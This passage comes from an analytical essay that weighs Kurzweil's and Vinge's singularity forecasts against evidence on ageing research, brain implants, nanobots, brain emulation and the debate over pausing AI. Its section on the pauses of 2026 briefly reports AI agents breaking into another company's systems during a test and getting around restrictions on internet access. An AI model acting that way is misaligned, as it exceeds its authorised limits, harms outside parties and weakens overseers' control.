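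These results may not carry over to people. De Grey, who is more optimistic than most, argued that a restricted diet adds about the same amount of time to the lives of long-lived and short-lived species, so a gain that is large for a mouse would be very small for a person. He therefore favoured repairing the damage that ageing causes. As a first milestone, he proposed taking mice two-thirds of the way through their normal lives and tripling the time they had left. He thought this likely within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year, but it had not been achieved by 2014.

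Partial cellular reprogramming is currently the most prominent attempt at repair. Four proteins, the Yamanaka factors, can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its identity, so researchers try to stop the process early, when the cell has recovered some youthful function but still does its job. David Sinclair of Harvard has used the method to restore sight in mice with damaged optic nerves. His company, Life Biosciences, planned the first human trial for 2026, using a virus to deliver three of the four factors into the eyes of people with glaucoma or a related form of nerve damage. Success would show that reprogramming can repair a human nerve, but not that it extends life.

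Evidence from cells is weaker still. The company NewLimit announced that it had a prototype drug that "reverses the age of some human cells" and restores their lost functions. Such claims rest on biomarkers, measurable signs that usually change with age, and a drug can change these signs without affecting what eventually kills people. Treating a whole body is also much harder than treating a dish of cells. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a cancer cell biologist, expresses doubt that reprogramming can hold back ageing throughout the body without serious side effects.

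Drugs that clear senescent cells are in early trials and have not been shown to lengthen human life much, according to Zerkalo.az's *Прогноз*. Ynetnews found that most work on ageing was still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, often aimed at one disease. No treatment has yet been shown to extend human life substantially by acting on ageing.

### Why human trials take years

To prove that a treatment lengthens life, researchers have to compare deaths from all causes among treated people and similar untreated people. How long this takes depends on the size of the effect.

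Suppose a trial enrols 10,000 Americans aged about 70 and treats half of them. A drug that cut their death rate by 10 per cent would offset about one year of ageing. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 2,800 deaths for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, which would take more than eleven years. If the drug halved the death rate, they would need only about 65 deaths, which would take six months. A trial could therefore show quickly that a very powerful treatment works, and the fact that none has done so yet is some evidence that nobody has tested such a treatment.

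Even that trial could not show whether the benefit lasts, because a promise of twenty extra years can be confirmed only after patients have lived them. Kurzweil also expects the medicine of 2050 to keep 100-year-olds alive to 150, and the medicine of 2100 to treat whatever goes wrong at that age, but doctors cannot observe the diseases of 150-year-olds until people live that long.

AI could shorten the earlier stages. Kurzweil told Science Friday that people had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins before the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted those of 200 million. He expects computers to propose and test millions of possible drugs for each problem. His favourite example is a COVID-19 vaccine that took two days to design and ten months to develop. The example supports him on design, but most of the ten months went on testing and manufacture. Testing a treatment for ageing could take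 much longer, because ageing takes decades, while COVID-19 makes people ill within days.

Kurzweil proposes replacing the human trials as well. He expects "simulated humans" by 2030, and simulators that produce some key safety and effectiveness data in hours. The simulations could cover far more patients than any real trial and a much wider range of illnesses. He accepts that people will worry about simulations missing a danger, but thinks their effectiveness will outweigh that worry. Researchers would still have to check the simulators against real patients. They have plenty of records of short-term effects such as toxicity, but none of the effects of decades of anti-ageing treatment, because nobody has yet been treated for that long.

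## Merging with machines

Medicine could at best keep the human body working. The other way to go beyond biology is to join the brain to machines or replace it with one. Kurzweil proposes using nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels. In a 2024 interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he said that they would enter the brain by this route, without surgery. Mediafax reports that he expects them in the 2030s. They would connect the neocortex, which handles language and reasoning, to "a synthetic neocortex in the cloud", a phrase from a 2014 talk quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

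Intelligence has no agreed unit in which to measure a millionfold increase. Kurzweil's billionfold threshold for 2045, which he also gives in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, applies to all people and machines together. If he means computing power, remote data centres would supply nearly all of it, and the nanobots would carry signals to and from them. Anyone with a phone can already use a data centre, so the merger would mainly add a faster connection. Kurzweil seems to agree, since at a company event in September 2026 he called phones a barrier that slows people's access to AI (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

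How fast information passes between brain and computer is a good measure of progress. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version of his paper, Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients (one bit is a choice between two equally likely options). A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would have to place a huge number of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast new pathway alongside the brain's existing ones would be harder still, and he suggested experiments in which animal embryos grow their brains around the electrodes.

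### Brain implants

An implant records electrical signals from neurons while a person tries to move or speak. Software learns which signals go with which movement or sound and turns the signals into commands or words.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, inserts flexible threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes, according to *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them* (Blackwell, 2026). The first patient received the implant in January 2024, and more than thirty people had taken part by November 2026. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that American regulators that month let the company start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, which causes gradual paralysis. Silverman (2026)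 notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

The best-documented speech implant belongs to Casey Harrell, a campaigner with ALS who joined the BrainGate2 trial in 2023. Surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in the area of his brain that controls speech, according to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. The review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* gives the system's accuracy as 97.5 per cent with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. According to the news report *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026), Harrell used it to communicate more than 1.9 million words in nearly two years.

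The next table compares the published rates with those of able-bodied people. The mouse and Neuralink figures are the company's own, as reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and the conversation figure is typical for English.

| Person | Task | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied computer user | Moving a cursor with a mouse | 8–10 bits per second |
| Neuralink participant | Moving a cursor by thought | over 10 bits per second |
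| Neuralink participants | Typing with imagined fingers | up to 40 words a minute |
| Casey Harrell | Speaking through the implant | 56 words a minute |
| User of another speech implant | Speaking through the implant | 78 words a minute |
| Able-bodied speaker | Conversation | about 150 words a minute |

Choosing one word from 125,000 takes about 17 bits if all are equally likely. Harrell's 56 words a minute therefore convey at most 16 bits per second, and fewer in practice because some words are much more common than others. That is less than a sixth of Vinge's lower benchmark and about 1/60,000 of his upper one.

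Paradromics, a rival company, claims more than 200 bits per second on its *Clinical Study* web page. That figure comes from tests on sheep and measures how much information about sounds the electrodes picked up, not how fast a person could communicate. The company implanted its device in a patient for long-term use in June 2026 and later announced that she could speak her own words through it.

These results matter greatly to people who cannot speak or move, but the implants offer healthy people little that hands and a voice don't already provide. They also mostly read intended movements or words from the brain rather than put knowledge into it. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil expected implants to improve memory and thinking in the 2020s, which would require them to do much more than read signals.

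### How far electrodes have to go

The human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, so Neuralink's implant has one electrode for every 16 million of them. Reaching one per neuron would take 24 doublings. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, 24 doublings would take nearly 170 years. If the number doubled every year, as Kurzweil expects of information technologies, implants would reach one electrode per neuron in 2050.

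A useful connection might need far fewer electrodes. The optic nerve carries everything one eye sees along about a million fibres, and an implant could match that number after ten doublings. That would take seventy years at the historical rate and ten at Kurzweil's. On this measure, the 2045 forecast is possible if electrode counts start growing much faster than they have.

Damage to the brain makes this difficult. Every thread displaces tissue (Inside BCI, *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*, 2026), so engineers can't keep adding threads. About 85 per cent of the electrodes stopped working in Neuralink's first patient (Blackwell), and only 39 per cent worked in the second (Popular Science, *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*). Neuralink says that its later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. Paradromics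 (2026) reports stable recordings for more than four years, but in only two sheep.

The Neuralink patent describes a way to avoid using the threads. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the brain. These neurons would grow into the brain, and a device would read them with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. The patent alone is not evidence that the method works.

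### What a nanobot would have to do

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagined nanobots that people could swallow or inject, which would avoid surgery. The nanobots would take up positions in the brain's capillaries, where they would detect nearby neurons firing, trigger or suppress that firing, and communicate with one another by radio. They would create virtual reality by blocking signals from the real senses and supplying artificial ones, and add intelligence by linking neurons to one another and to outside computers. They could also leave on command.

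Part of this is plausible. Most neurons lie within about 0.02 millimetres of a capillary. Kurzweil also cited German researchers who had made a living leech move by using transistors that detected and triggered its neurons without touching them.

The number of nanobots is a problem. He wrote that they could occupy "billions or trillions of positions". A red blood cell has a volume of about 90 cubic micrometres, so a hundred billion robots that size, roughly one per neuron, would take up about 9 millilitres. A trillion would take up about 90 millilitres, more than all the blood in the brain at any moment. The robots would therefore have to be much smaller than blood cells, which would leave less room in each for a computer, a radio and a source of power.

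### What small robots can do now

Researchers have built very small devices that deliver drugs in animals. In 2018 Suping Li and colleagues folded strands of DNA into tubes less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre long and injected them into mice with cancer. On contact with a protein on the tumours' blood vessels, the tubes opened and released a clotting enzyme, which cut off the tumours' blood supply. In 2024 a team in Barcelona reported that particles propelled by a reaction with urea carried a radioactive drug into bladder tumours in mice and shrank the tumours by about 90 per cent. Both kinds of device respond to chemicals around them, but neither runs a program or sends messages.

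Larger devices can be steered. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich used magnets outside the body to guide a drug-carrying capsule through the blood vessels of pigs and the fluid around a sheep's brain. The capsule was far too wide to fit through a capillary.

The result closest to Kurzweil's idea came the same year from Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected the combination into mice. The immune cells carried the devices through the blood to an inflamed part of the brain. Infrared light from outside the brain then powered the devices, which stimulated nearby neurons. This shows that electronics can reach the brain through the blood. But the devices couldn't compute or transmit data about the neurons' activity, and they went to inflamed tissue because immune cells naturally go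 there.

Robots with an onboard computer are still much too big. In 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced a light-powered robot measuring about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres that can sense temperature and steer itself as it swims. Its volume is about 33,000 times that of a red blood cell, so it would have to shrink about 32-fold in each dimension to match one. Kurzweil wrote in his 2008 article that transistors were shrinking about fivefold in each dimension every ten years. If the whole robot shrank at that rate, it would be as small as a red blood cell in about 2047, too late for the 2030s.

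Subsense, the company whose event Kurzweil attended in September 2026 and which he has joined as an adviser, has a less ambitious plan. It wants to put magnetic particles into the brain through the nose and use coils in a cap to stimulate neurons and read their activity. The computing and control would happen outside the head, so the particles would not be robots. Oreskovic reports that the company was still experimenting on mice and had only a non-working model of the cap.

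### Drexler and Smalley on building nanobots

Kurzweil's forecast required nanobots to be made by the billions. For this he relied on the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s that "molecular assemblers" could build almost any stable object by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, which would make very small machines cheap.

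The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all, and the fingers would not fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. Atoms would also stick to the fingers, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

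Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. Ribosomes in every living cell build proteins by bringing molecules together in a set order, so molecular machines can do this kind of work. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water and can make only the materials of living things, not steel or silicon chips. Drexler expected his machines to work without water, using a different chemistry that he had analysed in theory.

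Smalley was right that pushing molecules together doesn't guarantee the desired reaction, and Drexler was right that the fingers Smalley criticized were not part of his design. Neither could cite a working assembler or an experiment that ruled one out. The US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006, found that nobody could reliably predict what such machines would achieve, and recommended experiments.

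The dispute over assemblers doesn't settle whether nanobots are possible, because there are other ways to make them. DNA devices assemble themselves in huge numbers but can do very little computing. Chip factories make excellent computers, but the robots they make are too large. For Kurzweil's forecast to come true, someone would have to find a way to combine these advantages within about ten years. A working assembler would be one way.

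### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would replace the biological brain with a working model of it. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to record how its cells connect and behave, then build the model from the scan. Kurzweil thought this would require understanding how small groups of neurons work, but not how the brain produces thoughts. He expected complete maps of the human brain by the 2020s.

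The table shows how far scientists have come. They made all these maps by cutting dead tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing the slices with electron microscopes and tracing each cell from one image to the next.

| Tissue | Year of map | Cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
| Fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | about 50 million |
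| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2025 | over 200,000 cells of all kinds | 523 million |
| Human, whole brain | none | about 86 billion neurons | about 100 trillion |

Dorkenwald and colleagues published the fly map in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, and a large American project called MICrONS produced the mouse map. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and more than a million times the volume of the piece of mouse cortex. The mouse data take up 1,600 trillion bytes, so images of a human brain in the same detail would take up about two billion trillion. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that a complete brain scan would take thousands of trillions of bytes, which is about the size of the MICrONS images of one cubic millimetre. A finished map is much smaller than the images it comes from, but scientists have to make and process the images first.

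Even a small nervous system is hard to simulate. Scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for forty years and still can't reproduce all its behaviour from it. The diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how experience changes it. Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the connections.

Research on the fly is more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model from the wiring diagram of the fly's brain, treating every neuron as a very simple unit. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. That is impressive for such a crude model, but a reflex is far simpler than a memory or a personality.

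*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, is the most recent broad assessment of brain emulation. It divides the task into recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model that runs and interacts with a body. The MICrONS team did the first two on the same piece of a mouse's brain, recording about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos and mapping the wiring after its death. Nobody can record a whole human brain in such detail, because microscopes can image only a little way into living tissue and electrodes reach very few neurons. Faster computers would help process the images and run the model, but they wouldn't supply the missing recordings.

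### Whether the person survives

Even a perfect emulation of someone would raise a problem of identity, which Kurzweil set out in 2001 with himself as the example. He began with the view that a person is a pattern rather than a particular set of atoms, because the body constantly replaces its atoms, as a stream replaces its water, while their arrangement stays much the same.

He then supposed that scientists scan his brain while he sleeps and run the copy on a computer. The new Ray remembers growing up in Queens and believes the procedure worked. But the old Ray wakes up in his own bed and doesn't think he has moved into a machine. If the scientists then told him they no longer needed his old brain, he would not be reassured. The copy doesn't seem to be him, even though it has his pattern.

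In Kurzweil's next case, surgeons replace a few of Ray's neurons with artificial ones that do the same job. He feels like the same person, and his friends agree that he is. The surgeons continue, a few neurons at a time, until nothing biological remains. There is never a second Ray or a moment when he seems to die. But the final result is the same as if they had made a copy and destroyed the original, so Kurzweil concluded that gradual replacement also ends the old Ray. He then noted that the body gradually replaces its own matter too, which would seem to mean that everyone is constantly being replaced, and he left this puzzle unresolved.

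It is doubtful that the two procedures are equivalent just because they have the same result. In gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain and helps produce its next thoughts, whereas a copied brain starts separately. Someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken process can accept that a person survives gradual replacement but not copying.

Philosophers disagree about what survival requires:

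- On the psychological view, a person survives if their memories, character and intentions continue in the right way. Supporters can accept an emulation, but they have to explain what happens when there are two.
- On the biological view, which Eric Olson defends, a person is a living animal. An emulation is not that animal, so the person does not survive in it.
- Derek Parfit thought that identity was the wrong thing to care about. If a copy continues someone's mental life, he argued, that is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the copy is not strictly the same person.

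In the 2010 paper that contains his argument for superintelligence, David Chalmers considers gradual replacement of neurons the safest method of uploading. He thinks consciousness is unlikely to vanish when a particular neuron is replaced, or to fade away while the person behaves normally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that he ran with David Bourget, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person whose brain is replaced with a digital emulation dies, and 27 per cent towards the view that the person survives.

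No experiment could settle whether an emulation of a person is the same person, since it would claim to be the original either way. Observers could confirm that emulations exist and behave like particular people, but not that those people had escaped death.

Vinge argued that even if the person does survive, a mind that stays the same size can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live forever, it would have to keep growing, and eventually it would have little in common with the person it had once been.

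### Amplification without implants

Vinge's own route requires no surgery or nanobots. He wrote that every improvement in people's ability to find and communicate information is "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. By this definition, working with AI clearly amplifies people's intelligence, but so does using a telephone or a library. His condition for the singularity is much stricter, because users must count as superhumanly intelligent.

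A person with an AI system can do things that no unaided person could, but if the machine could do them just as well alone, the person adds nothing to the result. To count as a superhuman mind in its own right, the pair should perform better than both the best unaided people and the machine alone.

Chess was an early test of teams that combined people and computers. Vinge suggested in 1993 that tournaments should admit such teams, and some organisers later did. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were better at judging which program to trust and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves.

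*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to outperform both when the person was better at the task than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments predate today's systems, which are stronger on many tasks, so the AI is probably now the better of the two more often.

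In a medical trial published the same year, Goh and colleagues gave doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Adding a doctor apparently removed most of that advantage, perhaps because the doctors didn't know when to trust GPT-4.

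A convincing test would randomly assign the same hard tasks to people, AI systems and human-AI pairs, and have judges score the results without knowing who produced them. The AI working alone should get the same budget as the pair, so the money that would have paid for an expert's time might pay for hundreds of extra attempts. Users' impressions are not enough. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer.

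AI research is one area where people probably still contribute, since OpenAI's automated research intern often needed human help with longer tasks. Researchers would have to compare human-machine teams with machines working alone each time a new model came out, because a better machine could eliminate the benefit of a human partner, as happened in chess.

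## Whether the outcome is inevitable

The sixth premise of the forecast is that nothing stops the process. This could mean that the singularity will happen eventually, whatever anyone does, or that it will happen on schedule. A ten-year delay would disprove Kurzweil's dates but not the first claim.

Kurzweil treats his law of accelerating returns as proof that the singularity is inevitable, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Vinge was sure of the outcome ten years before he gave a reason for it. In 1983 he wrote that the process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important", as Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind forecasts of AI.

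### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he thought banning one would only ensure that someone else got it first.

This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose that two rival countries can each build a superintelligent machine. Building one brings a decisive lead if the other country abstains, and avoids defeat if it doesn't. Each country therefore builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, even if both would prefer that neither built one.

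The dilemma disappears if countries expect the machine to destroy whoever builds it, because finishing first then gains them nothing. Vinge thought that humans would not control such a machine and might die out, so it is odd that he expected terrified governments to keep racing. His best answer is that nobody has to take the last step knowingly. Every advance is useful, and he expected the decisive one to surprise even the researchers who made it. His argument is therefore strongest when nobody knows which improvement is the dangerous one.

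He applied the same reasoning to safety. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

### Kurzweil's argument from a law

Kurzweil relies on the historical record, in which computing kept getting cheaper through two world wars, the Great Depression and every recession since, and a new technology took over whenever an old one reached its limits. A speaker in *Transcendent Man LIVE*, a trailer for an event with Kurzweil, says the trend passed unharmed "through war and peace". The investor Steve Jurvetson went further in a talk at Stanford, *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), claiming that the trend had "absolutely no coupling to the economy". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil similarly describes recessions as a weak cycle after which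 the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without them.

Progress in computing has depended on events more than Jurvetson's claim suggests. It sped up sharply around the Second World War, when governments paid for machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. Kurzweil's own list of computers includes a British code-breaking machine. Jurvetson's claim also conflicts with one of Kurzweil's two derivations of double exponential growth, in which rising spending on computers speeds up the trend. Extra spending couldn't do that if the economy had no effect on the trend.

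More importantly, none of those wars and recessions was an attempt to stop computing, and governments at war wanted more of it. The record is good evidence that the trend can survive accidents, but very little evidence that it could survive a deliberate effort to end it. Kurzweil needs Vinge's argument to explain why people won't make that effort, and he has used it repeatedly.

### Joy's case for giving technologies up

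Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, accepted much of the forecast but argued for restraint. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired (2000), he wrote that computing power could make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics mainly because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. He thought defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. He concluded that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

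Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. The United States had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy. International conventions followed, on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy also described the failure to give up the atomic bomb. Physicists began work on it for fear that Hitler would get one, but they carried on after Germany surrendered, and the United Nations never adopted a 1946 plan for international control.

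The precedent of biological weapons is also mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme, as one would expect from Vinge's argument. But the United States did not lose much by abstaining, because germs are hard to use in battle and it had other weapons. Countries would find AI harder to give up because it offers them much more.

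Joy thought checking compliance would be difficult but possible. It would take inspections of companies as well as laboratories, new protection for trade secrets, and engineers willing to report violations. He worried that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining and can spread freely. AI has turned out to be more like uranium than he expected, since training the largest models takes specialised chips and enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

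That advantage won't last. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, and computing power per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, the cost of matching today's best model falls more than a thousandfold in five years. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. A ban on large experiments would probably also slow the improvement of algorithms, but it would have to slow it a lot to make permanent enforcement practical.

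### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fears and said he had helped alert Joy to the dangers, but he objected to giving up whole fields of research. He argued that doing so would deny treatments to millions of sick people, be "economic suicide" in a competitive world, and drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would monopolize the expertise. He also argued that there was no single nanotechnology project to cancel, because the field resulted from a trend towards smaller devices throughout industry.

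He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler founded, under which engineers would agree not to build machines that could reproduce in the natural environment. Another was to make self-replicating machines fetch their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to something lethal. But people developed defences against computer viruses after the viruses had spread, and that might be too late for a machine that consumes living things.

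His reply undermines part of the case for inevitability. If engineers can agree not to build free-living replicators, then competition doesn't guarantee that every possible technology will be built. Restraint can work when a safer design provides most of the benefit. Vinge doubted this would be true of superhuman machines, but neither he nor Kurzweil had evidence either way.

The question became practical in March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil refused to sign. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) called the criterion too vague and warned that those who paused "may fall far behind" those who didn't. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause either. More than 30,000 people signed,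 but the companies carried on. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

### Trend, destiny and religion

Fisher and Severini argue that Kurzweil treats a trend as destiny. He starts with a trend in computer hardware, then extends it back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. He calls the growth of order "the ultimate story of our world" and has described the singularity as humanity's "destiny". This is teleology, which explains events by the goal they are moving towards.

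They contrast this with a weaker position they find in Nick Bostrom's work. Bostrom thinks a radical transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable has to be certain of both conditions, and a chart of past progress can't provide that certainty.

The historian Henry Adams had already made the same mistake. In 1904 he derived a "law of acceleration" from the doubling of coal output, and later extended it to human thought. By 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025. Sceptics can rely on curves just as heavily. Theodore Modis, who regards S-curves as the natural pattern of growth, estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent. US use is now around 92 per cent and still rising.

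Other critics compare the forecast with religious prophecy. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, said believers had promoted AGI as a "messianic thing that's going to save humanity". The forecast does resemble prophecy, because Kurzweil promises a transformed world and an escape from death, and he expects both within the lifetimes of many of his readers. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

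A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be right. Kurzweil hopes never to die, which may explain why he finds his dates attractive, but people without that hope can measure the price of computing. Those measurements count against his curve because chips are too expensive to fit it. His motives matter more where readers have to trust his judgement, as with the choice of milestones for a chart of evolution, and there they are a reason to look for independent evidence. The same applies to the motives of his opponents, and of executives who reject a pause that would cost their companies money.

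### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil quoted him in 2001 and disagreed, believing the trend had a deeper cause, but Isaac's explanation is plausible. Chip makers, their suppliers and software companies all planned for the next generation of chips to arrive on the expected date. Companies that missed the date lost business to those that met it, so the prediction helped coordinate the investment needed to fulfill it.

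A shared industry target can't fully explain why computing has become cheaper. By Kurzweil's figures, it had been getting cheaper for more than sixty years before Gordon Moore made his first prediction in 1965. A shared target also can't overcome physical limits, as the industry's failed forecast of clock speeds showed.

Kurzweil opened his 2001 essay with a joke about the same effect. He offered readers $40 trillion for understanding the essay, reasoning that share prices would triple if everyone adopted his view of growth, adding that amount to a stock market worth $20 trillion. Investors who believe such a forecast do supply money, which pays for the computers the forecast depends on.

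Several founders of AI companies have held such beliefs. Fisher and Severini cite Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which calls the coming change "unstoppable", and *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about the intelligence explosion, helped DeepMind get funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

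Belief in the singularity explains why people founded and funded these companies before they had anything to sell. It explains the technology less well, since the transformer came from researchers who were trying to improve machine translation. Once chatbots were earning billions, companies had ordinary commercial reasons to continue. The belief therefore probably sped up the development of powerful AI, but someone would likely have built it anyway.

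### The pauses of 2026

If belief can speed up development, fear might slow it down. The best evidence so far comes from the events of 2026, beginning in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is a clear example of Vinge's argument that competition keeps developers from stopping.

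Both leading companies nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

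These pauses show that companies can delay work without a law or an agreement with their rivals, at least when the delay sets them back only a little. The computing used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company that stopped adding computing for two weeks would have about 6 per cent less than if it had kept growing, and after six months it would have less than half as much. The summer's pause prevented very little, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

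OpenAI's next pause was broader. After an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It set no end date and said it would resume only with better safeguards. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Vinge had expected competition to favour the less restrained machine, but OpenAI held one back. One company's restraint can't prevent the singularity if others continue, however, and Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

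Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a general slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. A company loses little ground to its rivals by admitting evaluators but could fall far behind by slowing down alone, so even Amodei left the slowdown to a future agreement. Employees also appealed for restraint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is evidence that some of the people doing the work want restraint, but like the letter of 2023 it binds nobody.

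Governments could bind everyone within their borders. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. His refusal makes prevention much less likely in the near term, but it doesn't show that prevention is impossible, because a government that chooses not to slow development may still be able to. Vinge's claim was about governments in deadly fear, which Trump's was not. In the same week the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Any agreement to slow down would need contacts like these, though exchanging reports is a much smaller step than accepting limits.

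Even if prevention fails, delay could still matter, and a few years would be enough to make Kurzweil's 2029 date wrong. Despite his certainty, Vinge thought people could influence how the singularity began, just as a small disturbance can start an avalanche. "We are the initiators", he wrote, though he admitted that the right way to intervene might not be clear. OpenAI tried to exert this kind of influence when it decided to wait for better safeguards.

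## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have scored

The years 2029 and 2045 are still to come, but many of Kurzweil's earlier dates have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains dozens of predictions for 2009 and dozens more for 2019, about computers, schools, medicine and war. People who have checked his predictions put his accuracy anywhere from 7 to 94 per cent, mostly because they scored the predictions differently.

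### The scorecards

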